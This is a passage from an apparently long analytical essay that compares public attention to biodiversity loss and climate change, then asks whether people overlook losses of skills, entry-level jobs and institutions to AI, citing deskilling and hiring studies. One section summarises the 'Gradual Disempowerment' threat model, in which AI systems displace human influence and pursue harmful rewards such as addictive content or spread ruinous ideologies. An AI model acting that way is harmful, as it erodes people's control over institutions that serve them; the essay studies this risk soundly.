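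Other results are mixed. Political scientist Oleg Smirnov studied climate tweets from 2019 to 2021 (TBR News Media, *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says*). As Covid cases and deaths rose, the tweets became less negative, with less fear and anger, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022). But different people may have been tweeting about climate by then. Lampard, Graham and Jarvis (2024) surveyed 6,082 British adults in 2021 and found that, after allowing for differences between respondents, neither the pandemic nor the extra coverage around the COP26 climate summit had affected concern about climate change.

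A pandemic that closes schools and shops can push almost any subject aside, so these studies don't show that one environmental problem displaces another. Djerf-Pierre (2012) tested this more directly in *When attention drives attention*, using 50 years of stories from the main news programme on Swedish public television. When one kind of environmental problem got more coverage, the others tended to get more too.

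British and American newspapers don't show much displacement either. Veríssimo, MacMillan and colleagues (2014), in *Has Climate Change Taken Prominence over Biodiversity Conservation?*, searched eight of them from 1989 onwards. Biodiversity's share of articles stayed stable at about 0.51% a year, while climate's typical share rose from 0.26% before 2007 to 1.38% afterwards. But biodiversity coverage might have grown if climate had not become so prominent, since the evidence of biodiversity loss was growing.

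In this study, climate first overtook biodiversity in 2005, five years after Legagneux and colleagues found that a gap opened. Veríssimo and colleagues counted articles that contained "conservation" together with a word such as "species", "nature" or "environment", which would include some articles about saving energy. Both studies found that the gap appeared in the early 2000s, but the exact year depends on the search terms, so a difference of a few years shouldn't decide whether an explanation is accepted or rejected.

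There is somewhat more evidence of competition for research money. At the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, climate's share of spending rose steadily to 8.11% in 2010, while biodiversity's share stopped growing in 2004 but did not fall, staying at about 0.65%.

Gallup's polls are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. UPI (2026) reports the latest figures, and the others come from Gallup's own records.

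| Year | Worry a great deal about extinction | Worry a great deal about climate |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45% | 40% |
| 2004 | 36% | 26% |
| 2010 | 31% | 28% |
| 2020 | 47% | 46% |
| 2025 | 40% | 40% |
| 2026 | 37% | 44% |

Until 2025, worry about climate change and worry about extinction mostly rose and fell together. In 2004, when newspapers were already increasing their coverage of climate change, more Americans worried about extinction than about climate change. Climate change's seven-point lead in 2026 could be the start of a shift, but one survey of 1,000 people is not enough to tell.

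### Better lives on a poorer planet

Biodiversity loss might also get less attention because it has done people less harm so far than conservationists expected. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment examined 24 ecosystem services and found that 15 were declining. Meanwhile, people around the world were becoming healthier, richer and better educated. Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues (2010), in *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox*, asked how both could be true. They measured well-being mainly with the UN's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person, and tested four explanations:

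1. **Well-being is really falling, and the index misses it.** They rejected this. Other measures, such as literacy and happiness, tend to rise with the index, and poor and rural countries were also improving. Some measures of personal security had worsened, but not enough to reverse the overall trend.
2. **Food matters more than the other things nature provides.** The evidence supported this at the global scale. Harvests had grown faster than the population, and the benefits seemed to outweigh the losses elsewhere. The balance can change locally, however. In Thailand, turning a little mangrove forest into shrimp farms increased the total value of the coast, but clearing more of it reduced that value, partly because mangroves protect against floods and shelter young fish.
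3. **Technology has freed people from depending on nature.** They rejected this too. People had become more efficient, but their total use of most ecosystem services was still growing. Technology also tends to replace one service at a time. In a review of mangroves, coral reefs and seagrass, substitutes existed for only 5 of the 19 services these habitats provided.
4. **The harm takes time to arrive.** The evidence was mixed. Canada's cod fishery produced large catches for more than a century before it collapsed in the early 1990s, and it had not recovered after nearly 20 years of closure. But nobody could say how long such delays usually last or whether local collapses would add up to a global one.

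Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues found only weak evidence that the decline of ecosystems was reducing average human well-being worldwide. This is an important objection to the claim that the harm to people is already obvious. But their finding concerns the services people get from ecosystems, and a country can increase its harvests while losing many of its species. The finding also doesn't address the view that species matter for their own sake.

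*Global trends in nature's contributions to people* (Brauman, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed evidence from more than 2,000 articles on changes since 1970. It separated what nature could contribute from what people receive. Fish in the sea are a potential contribution, which people receive only if they have boats, workers and access to the fishing grounds. If they build more boats, the catch can rise for years while the stock shrinks, so someone who looks only at the catch would think the stock was healthy.

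Brauman and colleagues found that nature's potential contributions to people had declined in most of the categories they studied. But people received much more food and other materials than in 1970, partly because they used more land to produce them. The researchers also looked at how changes in nature affected people's quality of life, and found a clear decline in half of the categories. This is consistent with the rise in overall well-being. People can be better off than their grandparents were because of vaccines and higher wages, but worse off than they would have been with cleaner water and more fish.

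Substitutes can hide such losses from the people who bear them. Fertiliser keeps yields up on worn-out soil, and treatment plants clean water that wetlands once filtered. People pay for these substitutes through food prices or water bills, with no sign that the soil or the wetland is the reason. Averages can hide losses too. Many people in India probably died because vultures disappeared, yet life expectancy there rose during the same period.

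Biodiversity loss may therefore get little attention partly because people are responding reasonably to the harm they can see. But this doesn't justify giving it less attention than climate change, because human well-being has also risen while the planet has warmed. Past harm also isn't a good guide to how much attention a problem deserves if the damage is delayed and hard to reverse, as it was for cod.

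### Applying the three tests

The table shows how each explanation does on the three tests. Several of the causes are things biodiversity lacks, such as a metric or a public quarrel. For these, the last test is whether attention rises when biodiversity gets one.

| Explanation | Holds for biodiversity but not climate? | Fits the dates? | Does attention rise where the cause is absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
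| Lost contact with nature | Partly: city dwellers still feel the weather | No: contact was falling decades earlier | Mixed: birdwatchers are attentive, but many farmers and fishers are not |
| Shifting baselines | No, though climate has better records | No | Weak evidence, from surveys about British birds |
| No single metric | Yes | Poorly: climate had its figures in the 1990s | Only briefly, as with the million species |
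| Few felt events | Mostly | Partly: fits the growth after 2003 better than the start | Yes, for months at a time, as with Krefeld |
| Fragmented responsibility | Partly: billions burn fuel, but few companies supply it | Poorly | Mixed: whales got attention, but vultures did not |
| Obscure concept | Partly: few understood global warming at first | No | Yes for bees and whales, which also had other advantages |
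| Younger, poorer panel | Yes | Partly: climate coverage grew 10 to 15 years after the IPCC began | Yes in May 2019, but a lasting effect is unproven |
| No quarrel with sceptics | Yes | Fairly well | Probably, as with DDT |
| Climate absorbs attention | Yes | Partly: biodiversity coverage stayed level as climate coverage grew | Little sign of it: biodiversity's share was no higher before climate's rise |
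| Substitutes and delays hide the harm | No | No | Unclear: fear for food helped make honeybees news |

The best explanation for the difference in attention is that biodiversity loss produces fewer events that people feel than climate change does. This fits at least part of the timing, and in several cases an event drew attention to a decline that people had ignored. The dispute over climate science is also a good candidate, but the evidence for it is more circumstantial. The IPCC's head start probably helped climate change get more attention, since its reports gave journalists regular events to cover.

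Unlike climate change, biodiversity loss also lacks a metric, and responsibility for it is fragmented, but neither difference explains why the gap in attention opened when it did. A metric and a clear culprit may do more to keep attention on a problem than to attract it. There is little evidence that climate change has taken coverage or concern away from biodiversity.

Shifting baselines and hidden harm explain why people miss slow losses in general. Both apply to warming as well as to wildlife decline, so they can explain low attention to both problems but not most of the gap between them. Lost contact with nature is mainly the same kind of explanation, although it affects attention to biodiversity somewhat more.

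No study has separated the possible causes of the gap in attention between climate change and biodiversity loss. Lyytimäki (2015) noted in *Prospects for environmental communication* that research comparing the coverage of two or more environmental issues is hard to find. Comparing only these two problems would also be insufficient, because climate change's advantages tend to occur together. A single IPCC report can provide a number, a news event, a basis for negotiations and something for sceptics to attack. To tell which of these matters most, researchers would have to follow many problems over several decades, including some with only one or two of the advantages. The hole in the ozone layer, for instance, had a striking image and few manufacturers to blame, while acid rain had visible damage but many polluters.

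## What people may be losing to AI

Shifting baselines and hidden harm can make people overlook slow losses of any kind, including losses to AI. But before asking whether people are overlooking such losses, one has to know what they are losing, if anything. There are three main candidates, and each leaves different evidence:

- **Roles** are jobs and positions of judgement, such as a trainee accountant's post or a judge's power to set a sentence. Lost jobs appear in payroll data. Lost judgement doesn't, because someone can keep a job title while software makes most of the decisions.
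- **Skills** are abilities that people keep up by practice. Their loss becomes visible only when someone has to work without the tool.
- **Institutions** are bodies and customs that depend on people taking part, such as courts, universities and newspapers. Their names and buildings may not change, so researchers have to count what people actually do there.

These losses can happen separately. A doctor may keep her job but lose some of her skill, while a profession that stops hiring beginners can keep its skills for decades.

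### Finding polyps without the machine

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors working without it.

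*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had become used to an AI tool performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

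The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, but other things changed too. The later patients were slightly younger and more often men. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may search less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each search took. The centres with the best results beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect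 if those results had been partly luck. Much of the overall fall came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance.

The examinations that did use AI in those months are also puzzling, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before the tool arrived. Perhaps the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and the tool only partly made up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors may have lost little or no skill.

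Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. The doctors still examined nearly half of their patients without the tool, and abilities built over 28 years should not fade in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which doctors read mammograms less well when they expected AI support. A lapse of attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, for instance by reminding doctors that the tool is off.

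### Learning to program with an assistant

The Polish doctors had learned their skill long before AI arrived, but beginners who use AI may never learn theirs. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library.

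The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why a program fails. People need this skill to check the code that AI writes. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Because the assistant was assigned at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. But it covers a single session with a quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how much the two groups would know after a year at work. Among people given the assistant, those who asked it to explain things tended to do much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code for them. But people chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

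None of these programmers lost an ability they once had, but a profession could still lose one if each group of beginners learned less than the people it eventually replaced.

### Fewer first jobs

Beginners also need someone to hire them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, supplied by the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, which they call exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment changed as follows:

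| Workers | Change |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35 to 40, all occupations | +11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

The study's main figure is that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed occupations. For every 100 young workers in 2022, exposed occupations now have 89, which is 19% less than the 110 in less exposed occupations. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

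Employers mostly opened the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The gap has kept growing, and by the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it more to support their own work, employment has been flat or risen. Young people have also lost ground in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks, while experienced workers have gained in work that relies on knowledge from practice.

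AI may not have caused the gap. When the first version of the study came out, economists at Google blamed interest rates instead (Fortune, 2026). The researchers reply in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI. They therefore call their findings early indicators, not estimates of AI's effects.

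According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is suspiciously early for an effect of ChatGPT, which came out on November 30 that year. Few employers can have changed their hiring because of it within a month.

### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Yet firms that report using AI intensively have not grown or shrunk differently from other firms, and fewer people are leaving their jobs.

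Fewer departures could explain part of the fall in hiring. Suppose 15 people leave a firm each year and it replaces everyone who leaves. If only ten leave, it hires a third fewer people, though it has cut no jobs and may not use AI. This would explain the larger fall in hiring in occupations exposed to AI only if departures had also fallen more there.

Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office jobs fell 28% and that the jobs people can do from home tend to be the easiest to automate. That overlap makes it hard to tell whether AI or remote work caused the drop, although the American gap remained when researchers allowed for remote work.

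A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI is driving the decline in youth hiring in Canada (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). An earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of the occupation's exposure to AI.

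The Centre for the Study of Living Standards (CSLS, 2026) calculates that weak hiring accounts for more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment in Canada. The problem is worst among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in places like shops and restaurants, where a language model can do little of the work. Weak hiring without mass layoffs can also happen in an ordinary slump, so it is not a reliable sign that AI is affecting jobs.

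Together, these studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced some entry-level hiring in the United States, and perhaps in France, but none shows a general loss of jobs. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms' use of AI is still modest.

All these studies count jobs and contracts. If a loan officer who used to weigh each application now approves whatever the software recommends, she still counts as one employee in the same occupation. Human judgement at work could decline greatly without any change in these figures.

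### Courts, universities and the press

Two law professors at Boston University, Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, consider the effect on institutions in their essay *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They are mainly concerned with the rule of law, universities and a free press. In their view, such institutions last because the people in them build up expertise, argue with one another and answer for their decisions. This is also how institutions adapt when circumstances change. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI undermines it in three ways:

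1. It erodes expertise, because people hand over the work through which they would have gained or kept it.
2. It short-circuits decisions. A ready-made answer lets people skip the stage at which someone would have raised an objection or taken responsibility.
3. It isolates people, who ask a machine what they would once have asked a colleague.

Students on a university course could use AI to write their essays, and lecturers could use it to mark them. The university would still award degrees, and its statistics might even improve because marking would be faster. But the students and lecturers would stop learning from each other, and nobody would notice when the syllabus went out of date.

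Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", which goes well beyond the evidence. They argue that AI tends to damage these institutions, but they don't measure how much damage it has done. Institutions can also respond with rules, such as requiring students to take oral exams or judges to write their own reasons. And AI could give more people access to some institutions, for example by helping someone who can't afford a lawyer to contest an eviction.

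Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024), reports how activity on the site changed after ChatGPT came out. Activity had already been falling for other reasons, so the researchers compared it with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then much worse at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

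After ChatGPT appeared, experienced Stack Overflow users cut back on posting about as much as inexperienced ones, and the average quality of posts did not change noticeably. This suggests that the site lost more than simple questions from beginners, which it might have been better off without. Programmers who ask a chatbot instead may well gain, since it answers in seconds. But other people with the same problem lose out, because they can't read an answer given in a private chat as they could one posted on Stack Overflow.

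Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline at Stack Overflow, but none in programmers' groups on the discussion site Reddit. They suggest that stronger social ties protected the Reddit groups. People may keep taking part in an institution for longer if they go there partly for company than if they only want an answer. Courts differ from both sites because people cannot use a chatbot to settle a murder charge.

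### How small handovers could add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that losses in different parts of society could reinforce each other until people have little influence left. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though very imperfectly.
2. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It is also because these systems can't run without people's work and cooperation.
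3. If AI can do the work instead, the systems need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward harmful things, such as addictive entertainment. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which then makes it easier to replace more workers.
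6. If people lose influence over all these systems together, they may end up unable to command resources or shape what happens, and in the worst case unable to meet their basic needs.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need is a large part of why states came to offer schools and political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have less reason to keep its citizens content. In the economy, companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Culture also depends on people, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

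Competition would drive the process. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge. Firms and students might also stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over, which would make that more likely.

The process could look like success for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. High employment and rising pay therefore don't refute the hypothesis, which makes it hard to test early. A lasting fall in workers' share of income would be better evidence for it, since that share has been stable in the United States for over a century.

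Countries that live off oil offer a rough test of the second step. Many of them give their citizens few political rights, which fits the argument. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. A government's need for its people may matter more for winning rights than for keeping them. If so, democracies with strong institutions could last longer than the argument implies, provided AI does not weaken those institutions too.

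### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out opposition. The paper examines two gradual scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which every feedback loop makes matters worse. Jedlička points out that societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology, and others may organise against them. Countries may also diverge, with AI spreading quickly in one and slowly in another.

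Jedlička mainly argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Expecting powerful AI could likewise cause social upheaval before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI progress becomes explosive. The slow, quiet decline in the gradual scenarios would then be unlikely, because open conflict would break out long before the end.

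Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that the available remedies depend on one another. Voters could use the state to protect jobs, for example, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence the same state. This is a reason to expect opposition to struggle, but not necessarily to lose. Governments restricted whaling and DDT even though the companies that profited from them also had money and influence.

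Jedlička's objection shows that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable, but it could still happen if resistance is too weak or comes too late. Conservationists have had mass movements, treaties and some famous victories since the 1970s, yet biodiversity has kept declining. Neither side has evidence that could settle whether resistance to disempowerment will be strong enough and come in time.

### Old skills for new ones

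Much of this could be ordinary adaptation. Few people today can shoe a horse or use a slide rule, and hardly anyone considers this a loss to humanity. Economists at the bank BNP Paribas argue that innovation may make some skills obsolete but also requires new ones, a process Joseph Schumpeter called "creative destruction" in 1942. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in earlier waves of innovation, people stayed in work and real wages rose.

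The employment figures so far fit this view well. Total employment has grown, experienced workers in exposed occupations have kept their jobs, and young people have found more work in less exposed ones. Some of the 22-year-olds who would once have become junior programmers may be doing something else.

The colonoscopy study also looks less alarming from this angle. A patient cares that the adenoma is found, whether or not the doctor could have found it alone. If the tool is always on and doctors find more with it than they did without it, their unassisted skill matters little. But hospitals do switch such tools off. Zhou's hospital stopped using one after a three-month trial showed no significant improvement. If its doctors had come to depend on the tool by then, their patients would have been worse off than before the trial.

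Giving up an old skill is also riskier if people need it to supervise the new tool. Someone with a calculator can forget long division without much harm, because calculators are almost never wrong and the user still decides what to calculate. But programmers who can't debug can't tell when the AI's code is faulty. They could rely on another AI to check it, but then they would no longer be supervising the work.

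Kulveit and colleagues think the historical pattern may not hold for AI. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. If AI becomes better than people at nearly all mental work, there may be little other work for them to move to. No earlier machine could compete with people so broadly, so the history of machines like the loom can't settle whether people would find other work.

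For now, people could be adapting to AI and losing something at the same time. A firm that hires fewer juniors saves money immediately and still has its experienced staff. If those staff learned their judgement through junior work that no longer exists, the firm may not notice that it lacks replacements until they retire, 20 or 30 years later. By then AI may also be able to do their work, or there may be too few people left who know how to check what AI produces.

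## Which explanations carry over to AI

An explanation for the neglect of biodiversity carries over to AI only if the condition it describes also exists for human roles, skills or institutions and makes people pay less attention to their loss. There is some evidence on whether these conditions exist, but the case that they reduce attention rests mostly on an analogy with wildlife. The analogy is loose because people, unlike wildlife, can say when they have lost something to AI.

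### Less practice and less inclination

Christine Rosen, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, applied Pyle's phrase to life with technology in her 2024 book *The Extinction of Experience*. The review *on The Extinction of Experience* traces her title to Pyle's *The Thunder Tree*. Rosen argues that people increasingly experience the world through screens and apps, so they do fewer things directly. She thinks face-to-face conversation, a sense of place and even boredom are among the experiences at risk, according to Penguin Random House's *The Extinction of Experience*.

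Rothfeld (2024), in *Is digital technology leading us to the 'extinction of experience'?*, finds Rosen imprecise about how and why this happens and about what people are losing. Boredom and a sense of place are harder to count than Pyle's butterflies. But Rosen's version fits AI better than Pyle's in one respect. The child in Pyle's version loses contact with frogs because the pond no longer has any. Rosen thinks people now tend to prefer the virtual substitute, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Extinction of Experience*. Likewise, a programmer may let AI write her code because that is easier, though she could still write it herself.

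The loop that Soga and Gaston described for nature has a possible counterpart at work:

1. Someone hands a task to AI because it is quicker or easier.
2. She gets less practice and becomes worse at doing the task alone.
3. She can't judge the AI's work as well as before, and working unaided feels slower and more tiresome.
4. She hands over more tasks and checks the results less.
5. Employers stop setting time aside for unaided work, and newcomers find fewer colleagues who can teach it.

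Nobody has followed people through the whole loop, but experiments have tested parts of it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave people fraction problems and let some of them use an AI assistant, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In one experiment, the AI users solved 57% of those last problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. The comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who were bad at fractions, but could not spot them if the AI had supplied their answers. A second experiment corrected this by testing people beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

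There is decent evidence that people do worse after losing the assistant, and weaker evidence that they become less willing to try. People who had asked for direct answers did worst, but they had chosen to use the assistant that way. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show how long the effect lasts.

Using AI also seems to lead people to use it more. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56. One group predicted they would use AI on 33% of the tasks, but another group, who did the tasks, used it on 47%. In another experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Those who started with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, and the others for 27.7%. On average, people expected AI to save 56 seconds per task, but it saved fewer than eight, and it slowed them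 down on the easiest tasks.

Other results point the opposite way. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. The half who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of them had used AI to explain concepts. The benefit faded among the few who mainly had it write for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a trial in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. Whether the loop starts probably depends a lot on whether people use AI to understand the work or to avoid it.

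The idea of lost contact applies more loosely to roles and institutions. A graduate who never gets a junior post doesn't find out what the work was like, much as the child in Pyle's example never knew a wren. People also lose contact with an institution when they stop taking part in it, as many programmers did with Stack Overflow. But the claim that these people then care less about what is disappearing rests on the analogy with nature.

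### Do people notice their own deskilling?

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 staff at a North American hospital group during their first year with an AI tool that plans radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. After a few months, though, some staff grew uneasy. A doctor with 16 years of experience said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the specialists who draw up the plans admitted they had become slower at making them by hand.

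Staff were late to notice that their skills were fading, and all the official figures looked good at the time. One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked fine. In a workshop, staff described near-misses that they had not previously connected with fading skills. A minority had begun to practise deliberately. One made at least one plan a week without the tool, and another organised a weekly bet on what the tool would suggest, with a coffee as the prize. The evidence of decline is mostly self-reported, and the workshops may have encouraged staff to look for it.

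People may believe they are improving as they get worse. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge over four weeks whether news items were real or fake, with and without a chatbot's help. Their unaided accuracy straight after using the chatbot fell by 15.3 percentage points over the month. Yet 27% started out sceptical and came to say that the AI had taught them something, while 12% moved the other way. The study had no comparison group without AI, and unaided accuracy *before* each chatbot session did not change significantly, so there may be little or no lasting loss of skill. The 27% and 12% figures are also rough, since the paper uses the same person's answers to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

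Work done with AI is a poor guide to what someone can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles while using AI than they did afterwards without it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which people scored higher in logical reasoning with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done.

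Still, people are not always so mistaken. The students who had used AI in Contractor and Reyes's experiment estimated its effect on their scores quite accurately. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), knowledge workers' ratings of their own understanding of machine learning matched their test scores fairly well. But noticing a decline is harder than knowing one's present level, because it also requires remembering what one could do before.

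Some people worry that they are losing skills but can't show that they have lost any. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 64.2% of the software practitioners surveyed saw skill degradation as a problem, but cautions that their answers don't establish any measurable change in ability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence for deskilling as one contested colonoscopy study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. If the losses are still small, it is understandable that people miss them.

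### When few remember working without AI

People who learned a profession before AI can compare the two ways of working, but they gradually leave. If 10% of a profession's members leave each year and newcomers replace them, the share of original members after *n* years is 0.9 to the power of *n*:

| Years | Original members still there |
|---|---|
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 30 | 4% |

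If 5% of workers leave each year, 60% of those who worked before AI would remain after ten years and 36% after twenty. This assumes that veterans are as likely to leave as newcomers. If newcomers leave sooner, as they do in many jobs, the memory of work before AI would last longer.

Four years after ChatGPT came out, a profession with 10% annual turnover would still have about two-thirds of its earlier members, so generational amnesia can't yet have taken hold in many professions. If it does, it will be in the 2030s and 2040s. Today's level of concern may be a poor guide to concern then, because so many of the people who now worry remember what work was like before ChatGPT.

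A fall in hiring would change this. If employers stopped hiring beginners altogether, everyone left in the profession would remember the old way of working, but there would be fewer of them each year, and they would have no apprentices to tell.

People can also come to see a tool as normal within a few years, as they did with unusual temperatures. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found over three rounds of surveys that the share of respondents who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. But nobody has measured how long people remember what they could once do unaided.

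Baselines are easier to establish for skills than for wildlife. Nobody can count the fish of 1850, but a hospital can switch off its AI tool for a week to see how staff do without it, and a university can have students sit a 2019 exam by hand. *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls deskilling the most visible failure in medical training, because earlier assessments show that the person was once competent. Someone who never learned the skill has no such record to compare against. Institutions keep archives, but a court's archives don't show how much thought went into its old judgments and may not show who did the thinking behind its new ones.

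### What job totals leave out

Unlike biodiversity, jobs have a familiar metric, total employment, but it can hold steady even as a profession closes to beginners. Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff and loses 100 a year, whom it replaces with 60 beginners and 40 experienced people from other firms. If it switches to 20 beginners and 80 experienced people, it still has 1,000 staff. If every firm did this, they would eventually run out of experienced people to hire, but total employment might look normal for years. More detailed figures can show the change. In American payroll data, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown overall, while young people's share of it has fallen.

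Skills have only one partial equivalent, the Red List of Endangered Crafts, which the British charity Heritage Crafts has published since 2017. It applies the idea of an endangered-species list to skills. Heritage Crafts' *The Red List* defines a heritage craft as a practice that uses manual skill and traditional materials and techniques, and that at least two successive generations have practised. Barhydt's *Many Traditional Skills are at Risk of Disappearing* lists the grades as viable, endangered, critically endangered and extinct.

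*Endangered crafts* (Moles) reports that in 2023 the researchers assessed 259 crafts and put 146 on the list. By May 2025 the list had 165, including Welsh thatching and the carving of ships' figureheads. *Wanted* (Morris, 2025) reports that the number of critically endangered crafts had risen from 62 to 72 and the number of endangered ones from 84 to 93, though no more had died out. As with the list of threatened species, some of the increase may come from assessing more crafts.

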